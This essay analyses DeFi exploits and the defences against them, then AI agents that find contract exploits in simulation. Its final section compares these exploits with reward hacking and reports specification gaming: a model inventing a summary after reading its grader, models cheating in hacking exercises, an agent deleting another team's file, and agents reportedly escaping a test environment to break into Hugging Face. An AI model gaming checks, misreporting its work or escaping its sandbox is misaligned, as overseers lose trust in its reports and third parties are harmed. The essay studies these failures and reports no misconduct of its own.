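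Isolated markets put a risky token in a separate pool with its own depositors. On 10 December 2023, a faulty feed from Binance's oracle hit an isolated pool at Venus, which lost about $270,000. A Venus representative quoted by Unchained said no other pools were affected. ForkLog reported that developers paused three markets with similar price settings while the rest stayed open. During the Luna crash, Venus had to pause the whole protocol. The faults were different, so the losses aren't directly comparable, but isolation confined the 2023 loss to people who had chosen the riskier pool.

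Zbandut and Goldstein summarise a statistical study by Iftikhar, Wei and colleagues of the lenders Aave and Compound from 2021 to 2024. In older versions on Ethereum, a 1% increase in liquidations was associated with a 0.01% fall in the funds held. Newer versions on the Arbitrum network cap each asset and isolate volatile ones, and there the same increase was associated with a 0.07% rise. This is weak support for caps, because Arbitrum is also faster and cheaper, so liquidations there are less likely to fail. The study also concerns market stress, not exploits.

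How much a cap protects a lender depends on how low it is set. The theft from KelpDAO in April 2026 left up to $230 million of bad debt at Aave, according to Immunefi, even though Aave's newer version lets it cap each asset. Lenders tend to set high caps for popular collateral because every cap turns away borrowers, but popular collateral can fail too. Isolation also has drawbacks, because it divides deposits into smaller pools and prevents borrowers from using collateral in one pool to support a loan in another.

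Withdrawal limits slow losses but don't cap them. If a contract releases at most 5% of its remaining funds per hour, an exploiter stopped within the first hour gets at most 5%. After six hours, about as long as Venus took to pause, the loss would be 26%. Euler lost most of its $197 million within about 20 minutes, so a limit like this would have made a large difference there. But it would also delay honest depositors, who want their money most urgently when something seems wrong. If they expect a delay, they have a reason to withdraw at the first rumour.

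All these limits work without anyone having to predict the exploit. That is a considerable advantage, because many of the attacks in Wu and colleagues' collection had little to do with a price feed. But the limits don't make the contract correct, and depositors in the affected market still lose money.

### Snapshots, delays and vetoes

A snapshot counts the tokens each account held at an earlier moment, usually before voting opened. A flash loan can't affect it, because the loan begins and ends within one later transaction. If Beanstalk had counted only the deposits held when the exploiter submitted the proposals, the loan a day later would have added no votes.

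Snapshots don't stop people who buy their tokens in advance, as the bloc at Compound did. They also let a holder sell after the snapshot and still vote, with no remaining stake in the result. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes a time-weighted snapshot. If a DAO averaged each account's holdings over 30 days, a million tokens held for 12 seconds would count for fewer than five votes, and tokens bought 15 days before the count would have half their weight. Newcomers with an honest long-term interest would also have to wait for their full vote.

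There have been too few governance attacks to tell whether any of these changes has reduced losses. Beyer counts five between January 2022 and March 2026, costing $206 million in total, and Beanstalk's $181 million probably makes up most of that.

A higher quorum means a buyer needs more tokens to pass a proposal, but it also blocks ordinary proposals when turnout is low, as it usually is in DAOs. Compound's quorum did not stop the voting bloc.

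A timelock imposes a delay between approving a change and executing it. *Defending the Peg* (2026) tests one on a deliberately vulnerable voting contract, where an attacker borrows votes, approves a proposal and executes it before repaying the loan. With the delay, approval and execution can't happen in the same transaction. But if the contract counts the borrowed votes and lets the approval stand, the attacker can repay the loan and wait. A timelock therefore works only if somebody reads pending changes and can cancel them, or at least if depositors can leave in time. Nobody recognised the harmful proposal during Beanstalk's one-day wait. Compound's delay gave opponents time to negotiate, and its vetoer can now cancel a proposal.

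The same delay also holds up urgent repairs. Zbandut and Goldstein list it among the features that make DeFi lending riskier for depositors than ordinary secured lending, because operators can't change the settings during a crisis. Blizz is the clearest example. But an emergency rule that skips the delay, like Beanstalk's, can be worse than the delay because an exploiter can use it too.

Venus, a lending protocol, had separate rules for stopping the protocol and changing it. A few keyholders could pause it at once, but resuming it after the Luna crash required a vote and then a 48-hour timelock. A thief who stole the pausing keys could stop the protocol, which would hurt anyone who needed to withdraw, but couldn't use those keys to empty it.

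The Solana protocol Drift lost $285 million in April 2026 after attackers gained its keyholders' authority. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) records that the attackers then controlled which collateral the protocol accepted and how it set prices. The break-in belongs to class (c), and no price feed could have prevented it. A compulsory delay on new collateral and price settings might at least have given others time to notice. Changes that only reduce risk don't need the same delay. For example, a lender could lower a borrowing cap immediately when trading in a token nearly stops, and wait two days before raising it again.

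## How much did audits, proofs and monitoring prevent?

Borrowing caps and delays limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. Protocols also pay people to find flaws before an exploiter does, and try to stop exploits already under way. It is hard to measure how well this works because a flaw fixed before launch leaves no loss to count, so most of the evidence comes from failures.

### Tools that search for known faults

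*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five automated tools on the contracts from 127 attacks, which caused $2.3 billion in total losses. The tools could have stopped 11 of the attacks, which accounted for $149 million of those losses. All 11 involved re-entrancy, a fault that lets an attacker call a contract again before it has updated its records. Slither detected all 11, while three of the other tools detected none.

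Only 32 of the 127 attacks used a kind of fault that the tools check for. Re-entrancy has a recognisable form in the code, so a tool can search for it without a description of what the contract is for. The two most common causes of attacks were missing logic or sanity checks (42 attacks) and manipulated prices (29), and none of the five tools covered either. A tool would need a description of what the designers wanted to prevent in order to detect that a check is missing.

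The tools also raised many alarms unrelated to the attacks. They reported mishandled errors in 93 cases, although no attack in the sample had used such a fault. Chaliasos and colleagues also surveyed 27 developers and 22 auditors. Most auditors spent no more than a fifth of their time on automated tools, and 38% did not find them useful.

The 8% figure probably understates how useful the tools are, because the sample includes only faults that survived until someone exploited them. For example, several of the tools check for numbers that exceed the largest value a program can store, a fault that caused none of the 127 attacks, perhaps because developers had already learned to remove it.

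Other tools check code against properties that a person has written down. The study estimates that these might have prevented 47 of the attacks, but it based this on the type of attack and did not run the tools. It estimates that both kinds of tool together might have prevented 75. Since 47 and 11 add up to only 58, the 75 seems to include attacks that the automated tools were built to catch but missed.

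### What an audit covers

The 127 attacks are among the 181 incidents that Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) collected in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, which covers Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022. They also found that exploiters had attacked 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.09%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.49%) on the two networks.

Zhou and colleagues infer that an audit cuts the chance of an exploit by a factor of four, though they call this a rough approximation. Teams that hire auditors probably take more care in other ways, which would make audits look more effective than they are. But audited protocols may also hold more money and attract more exploiters, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

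Among protocols that exploiters did attack, the same researchers found no strong evidence that audits and pause switches reduced the harm. The two results are compatible because an audit can make an attack less likely by removing some flaws without limiting the loss from a flaw it missed.

Many losses come through parts of a system that no auditor examined, which is what one of Euler's auditors said happened at Euler. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* covers 135 incidents and found public records of earlier audits for 68 of them. In 46 of those 68, the exploiter got in through something outside the scope of every audit. In 20, at least one audit had covered the relevant part, and for the other two the public evidence was inconclusive.

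Incidents outside the audits' scope accounted for 94.4% of the money lost in the 68 incidents, or 72.1% without the two largest. Those two are probably the break-ins at KelpDAO and Drift, which a review of contract code could hardly have prevented. Still, in roughly three in ten incidents, the exploit happened even though auditors had looked at the part that failed. A depositor can't tell from the word "audited" on a protocol's website which of these risks remains.

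### Balancer's four years of reviews

On 3 November 2025, an exploit drained pools in version 2 of the Balancer exchange on nine networks. The security firm Cyvers put the loss at about $128 million (Bloomberg, *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer*, 2025). The code was years old, and several respected firms had reviewed it.

The cause was a rounding error. When someone requested a set amount of one token, the code rounded that amount down before calculating the payment, so the pool charged slightly too little. The difference was normally negligible, but the exploiter created conditions that made it significant.

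Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reproduces the code, in which a comment beside this step shows that the developers knew different amounts should round in different directions. They used one direction for all of them because they expected the effect to be minimal. The exploit belongs in class (b) because the code departed from a rule the developers recognised, although they did this deliberately.

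Certora, which specialises in mathematical proofs about code, was one of Balancer's reviewers. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the firm's own part in the history.

| Date | Reviewer | What it examined | Why the flaw remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of v2 | The flaw was not yet there |
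| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | A related kind of pool | Reported, with "undetermined severity" |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools | The proofs concerned other properties |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The kind of pool later exploited | The shared maths library was out of scope |

OpenZeppelin had also audited v2 before the flaw existed, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work there.

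In October 2021, Trail of Bits reported the vulnerability that it says the exploiter later used. Its auditors could not tell whether anyone could profit from the error in the pools they were examining, and they recommended thorough testing of every rounding step. When Balancer later used the same library in a new kind of pool, someone needed to check again whether the error could be exploited for profit, but the review of that pool did not cover the library.

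Few people regarded rounding as a serious danger in 2021. That changed after attackers used rounding errors to drain Hundred Finance in 2023 and attack Sonne Finance in 2024. Trail of Bits has since become stricter and would now give a "Weak" rating to the kind of arithmetic it rated "Moderate" in 2021. Balancer's deployed code stayed the same while attackers got better at exploiting such code. Someone would have had to reopen a minor finding two years later, and nobody seems to have been responsible for doing so.

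### What the proofs had proved

Testing runs a program on some inputs and checks the results. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it covers only the stated property.

In 2022, Certora proved two main properties of Balancer's pools, which give shares to people who deposit in them. The first was that users' shares never add up to more than the pool's recorded total. The second was that nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Both properties are sensible, and Certora does not report that the exploit violated either.

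For example, suppose a pool holds $100 and has issued 100 shares, and somebody takes $10 out of it by underpaying in a series of trades. There are still 100 shares, and users' shares still add up to 100, so the first property holds. Nobody created any shares, so the second holds too. But each share is now backed by 90 cents instead of a dollar.

Certora acknowledges that its properties "were not strong enough" and names two that would have exposed the flaw: a trader who exchanges one token for another and back should never end up with more than they started with, and no user's operation should reduce the value of a share. The second is much closer to what depositors care about. It seems obvious now, but the original two properties probably seemed sufficient in 2022.

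A proved property is another proxy for the designers' purpose. Formal verification can rule out bugs of class (b), where the code violates the written property, but it can't show that the property matches what the designers intended. For example, a proof that Mango never let anyone borrow more than the limit at the reported price would have held throughout Eisenberg's exploit.

Proofs also often cover a simplified version of the code. Certora had replaced some of Balancer's arithmetic with simpler assumptions to make the proofs manageable, and says this can hide small errors that build up. Balancer's third version has explicit rounding rules and simpler pools, and both Certora and Trail of Bits say it did not have the flaw. Even for that version, Certora could prove the there-and-back property only for simplified pools, and relied on tests where the calculations were too complex.

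### Checks inside the contract

A contract can also check an invariant every time it runs and cancel any transaction that breaks it. Developers don't need to know the flaw in advance to write such a check, because many exploits look unusual whatever their cause. They may move far more money than any earlier transaction, or repeat an operation that ordinary users perform once.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, tested this idea on 42 Ethereum contracts hit by 27 exploits. They took 23 common kinds of check from auditors, researchers and existing protocols. Their program set the limits for each contract from the first 70% of its transactions before the exploit. They then counted how many exploits the checks would have blocked, and how many honest transactions from the remaining 30% the checks would also have blocked. They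 also judged which exploits would still have failed if the exploiter had known about the check and adapted to it.

| Check | Exploits blocked, of 27 | Honest transactions blocked | Exploits that still fail if the exploiter adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computation | 18 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Limit on amounts | 18 | 1.6% | 12 |
| Broadest combination | 23 | 3.99% | 20 |
| Most selective combination | 20 | 0.28% | 18 |

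The study's abstract mentions 23 exploits and 0.28% in the same sentence, but they belong to different combinations. The broadest combination would block about 399 of every 10,000 honest transactions, and the most selective about 28. Since a contract may have many thousands of honest transactions and a single exploit, nearly all the transactions blocked by either combination would be honest.

The last column is at least as important as the first, because exploiters can read the code of a check as easily as the rest of the contract. A limit on computation appeared very effective against past exploits because exploiters had no reason to avoid it, but it would have been nearly useless against anyone who tried to. The better combinations hold up because they interfere with something the exploit needs. For example, they make an exploiter spread the operations over several transactions, which rules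 out a flash loan. Exploiters had used flash loans in 17 of the 27 cases.

Both combinations refuse calls from other contracts, so they would end much of the free combination of protocols that people call "Money Legos", a drawback that the percentages don't reflect. Chen and colleagues looked at ten of the honest transactions that the most selective combination blocked, and found no simple change that would have let any of them through. This may be acceptable for a lender that mostly serves individuals, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an exchange that other protocols depend on.

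Two transactions that the researchers first counted as false alarms turned out to be real exploits that nobody had reported.

People can also write a check for one particular contract. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, wrote such checks for 28 exploited Ethereum contracts, with access to the post-mortems, and confirmed that each check would have stopped the exploit. When they reran 108,637 earlier transactions, the checks changed the outcome of 1.4%, including some earlier exploits or misuse that the checks rightly blocked.

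The result of 28 out of 28 covers only contracts for which the researchers had found a working check. They failed to write one in 25 other cases, which they attributed to limited time and knowledge of the protocols. Counting those cases, they succeeded about half the time, even though they already knew how each exploit worked.

The 1.4% is also a misleading average. Two tokens account for about 93% of the transactions, and the checks on them almost never interfered. At Inverse Finance, the check would have stopped the price manipulation of June 2022 but disrupted 41 of 49 earlier price readings, because it allowed the price to vary by only 10%. At Yearn, an investment service, the check would have shut out the program that regularly invested depositors' money. Bobadilla and colleagues think better-adjusted checks would avoid such problems. That is plausible, but whoever writes a check has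 to know what normal use looks like as well as what an exploit looks like.

Three tools that write checks automatically reproduced only two of the 28 between them. Developers can add a check to a contract in a single line, so the hard part is knowing what to check, which was also the difficulty with Certora's proofs.

### How much time there is to step in

People may still be able to stop an exploit that the code allows. A flash loan leaves no time to react once it has started, but many exploiters first publish a contract of their own and use it later. Zhou and colleagues found that 103 of the attacks they studied (56%) left time between these two steps, when a defender could in principle have read the contract and worked out what it was for.

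For attacks on a protocol's design, the interval between publishing the harmful contract and using it averaged about an hour. In 2022 the researchers knew of no tool that could recognise such a contract that quickly. They suggest that exploiters may have allowed the interval for that reason, since they could have avoided it by publishing and using the contract in one transaction. If so, the 56% would shrink as monitoring improved.

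Protocols were slow to respond even after an attack had begun. Of the victims in the study, 87 had an emergency pause, and 51 of them used it within 48 hours. Only one used it in the first hour, and another 24 within six hours. The Euler exploit took about 20 minutes. The figures leave out exploits that were stopped before they caused a reportable loss, so they understate how well pauses work in general. They still suggest that, at least until 2022, most teams found out too late. In the researchers' statistical model, faster pausing and disclosure were associated with less harm, while audits were not.

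Balancer's experience three years later was mixed. Certora noticed the attack half an hour after it started, had identified the cause by two and three-quarter hours, and heard from Balancer's team after four and a half. Rekt's *Balancer* notes that Balancer's official account took over eight hours to confirm the exploit publicly.

The newest v2 pools fared better because they paused automatically, according to QuillAudits, a security firm. Crypto Radar News (2025) reports that the older pools the exploiter hit had no such function, and that depositors in the paused pools could still withdraw their share safely. Neither source is strong, but their accounts agree. Venus and Blizz differed in a similar way during the Luna crash.

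### Paying people to rescue the money

A bug bounty is little use during an attack because there is no time to send a report and wait for a reply. An outsider who wants to help may have to take the money before the exploiter does, which can look exactly like theft. White hats, or friendly hackers, therefore have good reason to ask for terms in advance.

Balancer had adopted such terms, called the Safe Harbor Agreement, before the 2025 exploit. In *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, @Xeonus and @0xDanko explain that a rescuer had to return all the rescued funds and would then receive 10% of them, up to $1 million per rescue. The rescuer also had to give their full legal name and pass identity and sanctions checks.

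Outsiders rescued about $3.9 million under this agreement, most of it on the Polygon network. Balancer and Certora together saved another $4.1 million from at-risk pools that nobody had yet attacked. StakeWise, which issued some of the tokens in the pools, separately recovered about $19.7 million. These sums are useful but small compared with the loss of about $128 million.

Three rescuers, who together had saved only about $49,000, gave up their bounties rather than identify themselves. On Balancer's forum, one user asked what message the identity checks sent to future rescuers. The checks protect the protocol from paying a sanctioned person or an exploiter posing as a rescuer. But a real rescuer may fear that the exploiter will retaliate if the rescuer's name leaks.

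QuillAudits reports that Balancer offered the exploiter 20% for returning the money promptly. For the full loss, that would be over $25 million, whereas an honest rescuer of the same sum would have received at most $1 million. The exploiter also faced possible prosecution, and Balancer was negotiating with someone who already held the money, but a pattern of such offers still weakens the incentive to rescue funds rather than take them.

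### Who holds the switch?

A pause switch requires depositors to trust its keyholders to use it in an emergency and only then, although smart contracts were supposed to make such trust unnecessary. The keyholders might panic, lose their keys, or follow an order from a government that wants to freeze one person's money. They could also use a pause to keep depositors from leaving a failing protocol. If developers promise that nobody can interfere with a contract, including a pause switch breaks that promise even if nobody ever uses it.

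The Balancer exploit showed how far such powers can extend. Berachain is a blockchain whose main exchange was built on Balancer's code. According to Rekt, its validators halted the whole network about two hours after the attack began, then changed its software to undo the damage. The operators of Sonic, another network, froze the exploiter's addresses, and Polygon's validators refused to process the exploiter's transactions. Gnosis Chain restricted transfers to other networks and later forked. All of these networks had been promoted as systems that no small group controls.

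The best reply is that depositors already depended on people who could intervene. Polygon's validators could always have refused a transaction, and depositors who believed otherwise were mistaken. When a pause is written into the contract, depositors can at least see in advance who can stop it and for how long. The pause power can also be narrow, as it was at Venus. Pausing one pool does less collateral damage than halting a blockchain, which affects everyone who uses it.

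This reply works well for exploits in which money is obviously disappearing, but less well when people disagree about whether an outcome is an exploit, as they did over the Compound vote. A depositor who trusts keyholders to recognise a theft may not have agreed to let them settle such disputes.

### AI agents that search for flaws

Until recently, the number of skilled people limited how much contract code anyone could search. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study of how well AI agents could do this work. The study was part of a programme run by the AI company Anthropic and MATS, which trains researchers. They ran all their tests in simulations, so no real money moved.

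Researchers collected 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together found working exploits for 207 of them. The models might have read about the older cases during training, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of those, about 56%, and took a simulated $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the success rate is a better guide to the models' ability than the dollar total.

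The researchers then tried two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two previously unknown flaws, with simulated proceeds of $3,694. Both flaws were coding faults of class (b). Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, slightly less than the average return of about $1.30 a contract.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in May that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated test, each of which people had exploited in 2026. Its simulated proceeds were $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model's. Total proceeds had been doubling about every 0.7 months among recent models, compared with 1.1 months among earlier ones.

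Twelve contracts are a small sample, and each was known to be exploitable. The test shows that a model can find a flaw where one exists, but it doesn't measure how many live contracts have one. The proceeds also depend heavily on how much money these contracts happened to hold. Still, the model succeeded on all twelve, which makes it hard to argue that such work still needs a human expert.

Defenders can use the same models. Xiao and colleagues built their test so that developers can run agents on a contract before launching it, and Cheng and colleagues have since released the test and its data openly. Anthropic at first held Mythos Preview back from general release and offered it to cyber defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. These steps could help defenders, but both studies measured attacks, and neither counted losses that an AI audit had prevented.

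The search of the 2,849 contracts found flaws in two of them, but the researchers could not repair either flaw or reach the developers of either contract. An unknown white hat rescued all the money at risk from one flaw and returned it to its owners while the researchers were still arranging a rescue. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real exploiter used it to take about $1,000.

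### Cheaper search and permanent code

Before launch, cheap searches for exploits mostly help the defender. A developer can spend a few dollars on a search, fix what it finds and search again before an exploiter has anything to attack. An agent that looks for profit also has an advantage over a proof, because nobody has to think of the right property first. If the agent ends up with money it should not have, something is wrong, though a person may still have to decide whether the profit was legitimate, as with arbitrage.

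If nobody can change a contract's code after launch, the advantage shifts to attackers, because the contract has to withstand every later generation of models as well as those that existed when its developers last checked it. Balancer's flaw survived four years in public view. Code that would have been safe from the searches of 2021 may still hold the same flaws and deposits when a search costs a hundredth as much.

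Falling search costs also make smaller contracts worth attacking. In the December 2025 study, running GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each faulty contract it found. Xiao and colleagues report that the amount of text their models had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. If search costs fell by the same proportion, finding each faulty contract would cost about $520, and attackers could profit from flaws worth less than a third as much as before. Many small contracts have no auditor, no monitoring and no developer who answers messages.

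A defender who finds a flaw in code that can't be changed has few good choices. Warning depositors also warns exploiters. Balancer warned depositors about an earlier v2 flaw in August 2023, and they withdrew most of the money in time, but an exploiter still took about $900,000 of what remained, according to Blockworks' *Balancer pools exploited after last week’s vulnerability reveal*. The defender can instead keep quiet and try to rescue the funds first, as Balancer and Certora managed to do for some pools in 2025, but someone else may find the flaw while they prepare.

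Replaceable code avoids this dilemma only if the replacement is quick. With a two-day timelock, anybody can read the repair before it takes effect and work out the flaw it is meant to fix, and cheap AI search also makes that easier. A protocol could pause first and repair afterwards, but its users would have to trust whoever can pause it. Depositors who chose a contract because nobody could alter it would then have to decide whether the people who control it are a greater risk than its undiscovered flaws.

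## How closely do these exploits resemble reward hacking in AI?

In the simulations of December 2025, AI agents emptied contracts because researchers had asked them to. The agents exploited the contracts' rules but followed their instructions, so this was not reward hacking, in which an AI system games the score it is supposed to earn. Still, reward hacking and contract exploits both raise a number that stands in for what somebody wanted. The closer the resemblance, the more AI developers can learn from ten years of losses with known dates and amounts. The comparison is an argument, not an established view among researchers.

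### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of situations and chooses an action in each. A policy, written π, describes how it chooses, possibly at random. A reward function gives a number for each action in each situation, and the expected return J(π) is the total that a policy earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. The true reward measures what the designers care about, and the proxy is what the agent is trained on. The two are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

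J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no two policies in a given set allow this, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable on that set.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable and unhackable proxies with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that gives one point for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot has to choose a fixed list of rooms. Any change that raises its proxy score gains the owner at least one point from the attic and bedroom combined, and loses at most one point from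 the kitchen.

But suppose the robot can also choose its actions at random. It could switch from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing otherwise. Its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5 and its true return falls from 1 to 0.5, so a proxy that was safe before is now hackable.

The main theorem generalises this. If the agent can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small range, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them is constant. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

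J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there. Two rewards that trade actions off at different rates will disagree about some mixture of them. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because they still leave room for such mixtures.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, where every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward that isn't constant can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse, so two such rewards can't partially agree.

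Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable if some behaviour scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if training is unlikely to produce that behaviour, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem explains why designers can rarely write a proxy that is safe under every policy, but it doesn't predict how often a particular proxy will fail.

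### A lending contract under the same definition

We can treat a borrower's plan as the policy, the safety margin that the contract calculates (the reported value of the collateral minus the loan) as the proxy, and what the savers gain or lose as the true reward. In the earlier example, an honest borrower deposits 10 tokens worth $100 each, while an exploiter deposits the same tokens and pushes the quoted price to $1,000.

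| | Honest borrower | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value of collateral | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Loan | $750 | $7,500 |
| Proxy: reported value minus loan | $250 | $2,500 |
| True reward: savers' result, before interest | $0 | A loss of at least $6,500 |

The exploiter's plan scores ten times as high on the proxy and far lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If a lender never lends, its proxy is constant and therefore unhackable, but also useless. If borrowers choose from a finite set of fixed plans, an unhackable proxy that isn't constant also exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this proxy is useful, though, because it could treat nearly all loans alike.

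Explaining the exploit requires a third function that the definition leaves out, the exploiter's profit. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, training pushes the agent towards a higher proxy reward. Nobody in a lending market tries to maximise the contract's safety margin. The contract only checks whether the margin is large enough, and the exploiter cares about it only because passing the check releases the money.

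The formal definition also leaves out cost. Under it, a lender is just as hackable when moving the price costs $1 billion as when it costs $421. Almost every lender is hackable by this definition, yet most have never lost money this way. The condition set out earlier, which compares the cost of moving a price with what the contract will pay out, is much better at identifying the lenders that somebody will attack.

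Finally, the definition requires the set of policies to be fixed in advance. Flash loans enlarged that set by letting people without capital carry out plans that only the rich could attempt before. A lender's rule and purpose could therefore become a hackable pair even if neither changed.

The damage a hackable proxy can do depends on how wrong it can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing a proxy further is merely useless or harmful depends on how common very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are. Price feeds are off by a small percentage on most days, but the price at Nostra was about 8,306 times the real one. The theorem covers gaps that follow a probability distribution, whereas an exploiter picks the gap, so extreme cases matter even more.

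### Adversarial Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal but can observe only a metric, and who permits every state in which the metric reaches a threshold. This setting is closer to a lending contract than Skalse and colleagues' setting, because a lender also uses a threshold.

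The regulator's metric can fail even without an opponent. It may contain noise, it may stop tracking the goal at extreme values, or the regulator's own intervention may break the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial Goodhart" for failures caused by an agent with different goals, and they divide these by whether the regulator offered the agent an incentive.

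In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and acts knowing that the regulator will rely on the metric. Avraham Eisenberg's exploit of Mango Markets fits this well. He knew that Mango would use its token's reported price to value his account, and he manipulated that price to get the valuation he needed.

In a "cobra effect", the regulator offers a reward and the agent collects it in a way that defeats the purpose. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to claim a bounty on dead ones. Euler's liquidation discount produced something very similar, because the exploiter created bad loans in order to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the cobra effect,

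agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric.

An AI system trained from scratch on a reward has essentially no old goal, so nearly all of its new goal comes from the metric. On this reading, reward hacking resembles what the cobra breeders did, while most of the large crypto exploits resemble adversarial misalignment.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) comes close to connecting the two literatures. It extends Goodhart's law to systems with several agents and takes many of its examples from markets. Enron, for instance, could legally raise electricity prices by timing the maintenance of its plants and power lines, because it knew how the market's software would respond. Manheim suggests that simple agents will be manipulated by agents with more accurate models of them. A smart contract is an extreme case, since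 anyone can read its code and predict exactly what it will do. But the paper predates the first flash loan and deals with Goodhart's law in general.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its predictions because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warned that the predictions might fail once models could do this.

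### How often AI systems game their tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings where an unintended action earns a high score. Three involve coding or a command line and five do not. These four give an idea of the range:

| Task | What earns a high score | What gaming looks like |
|---|---|---|
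| Solve a coding problem with one incorrect test | Passing every test | Code that satisfies the incorrect test |
| Complete written tasks, one of which is an empty file | An answer in the right format for each | An invented answer |
| Record confirmed sales at the end of a quarter | Reaching the quota | Recording an invalid sale |
| Help customers, then ask for a rating | Good ratings | Withholding the link from angry customers |

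Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the script that would check its work, and made up a summary in the required format.

They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. The trained model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the coding settings, the rate rose by 301%, compared with 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase probably came from greater skill, because the models without this training sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to cheat. The models are old by the standards of December 2026, so the cause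 of the increase is more informative than the ranking.

Other tests give very different rates. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the UK government, looked for cheating in exercises where a model has to hack into a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for four of them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs of similar exercises under three prompts. With the standard prompt, which did not warn against cheating, over a third of the successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits of comparable tests had found cheating in 0.3% of all runs or 3.4% of successful ones.

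The security startup Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using.

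| Source | Test | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, in The Next Web | Hacking exercises, 475 runs per model | Runs with attempted cheating | 9.1% to 14.1% for four models |
| Kouremetis | 23 hacking exercises, 22 models | Successful runs that involved cheating, standard prompt only | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios, 20 models | Runs with cheating | 0.8% to 62.8% |

These figures come from tests that give models an opportunity to cheat, so they don't show how often AI cheats in everyday work. They also combine specification gaming with intrusion, much as the headline totals for DeFi hacks do. When AISI accidentally gave one model an unsolvable exercise, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a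 group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. By the sorting test used for crypto exploits, that break-in is closer to the Bybit theft than to the Mango exploit.

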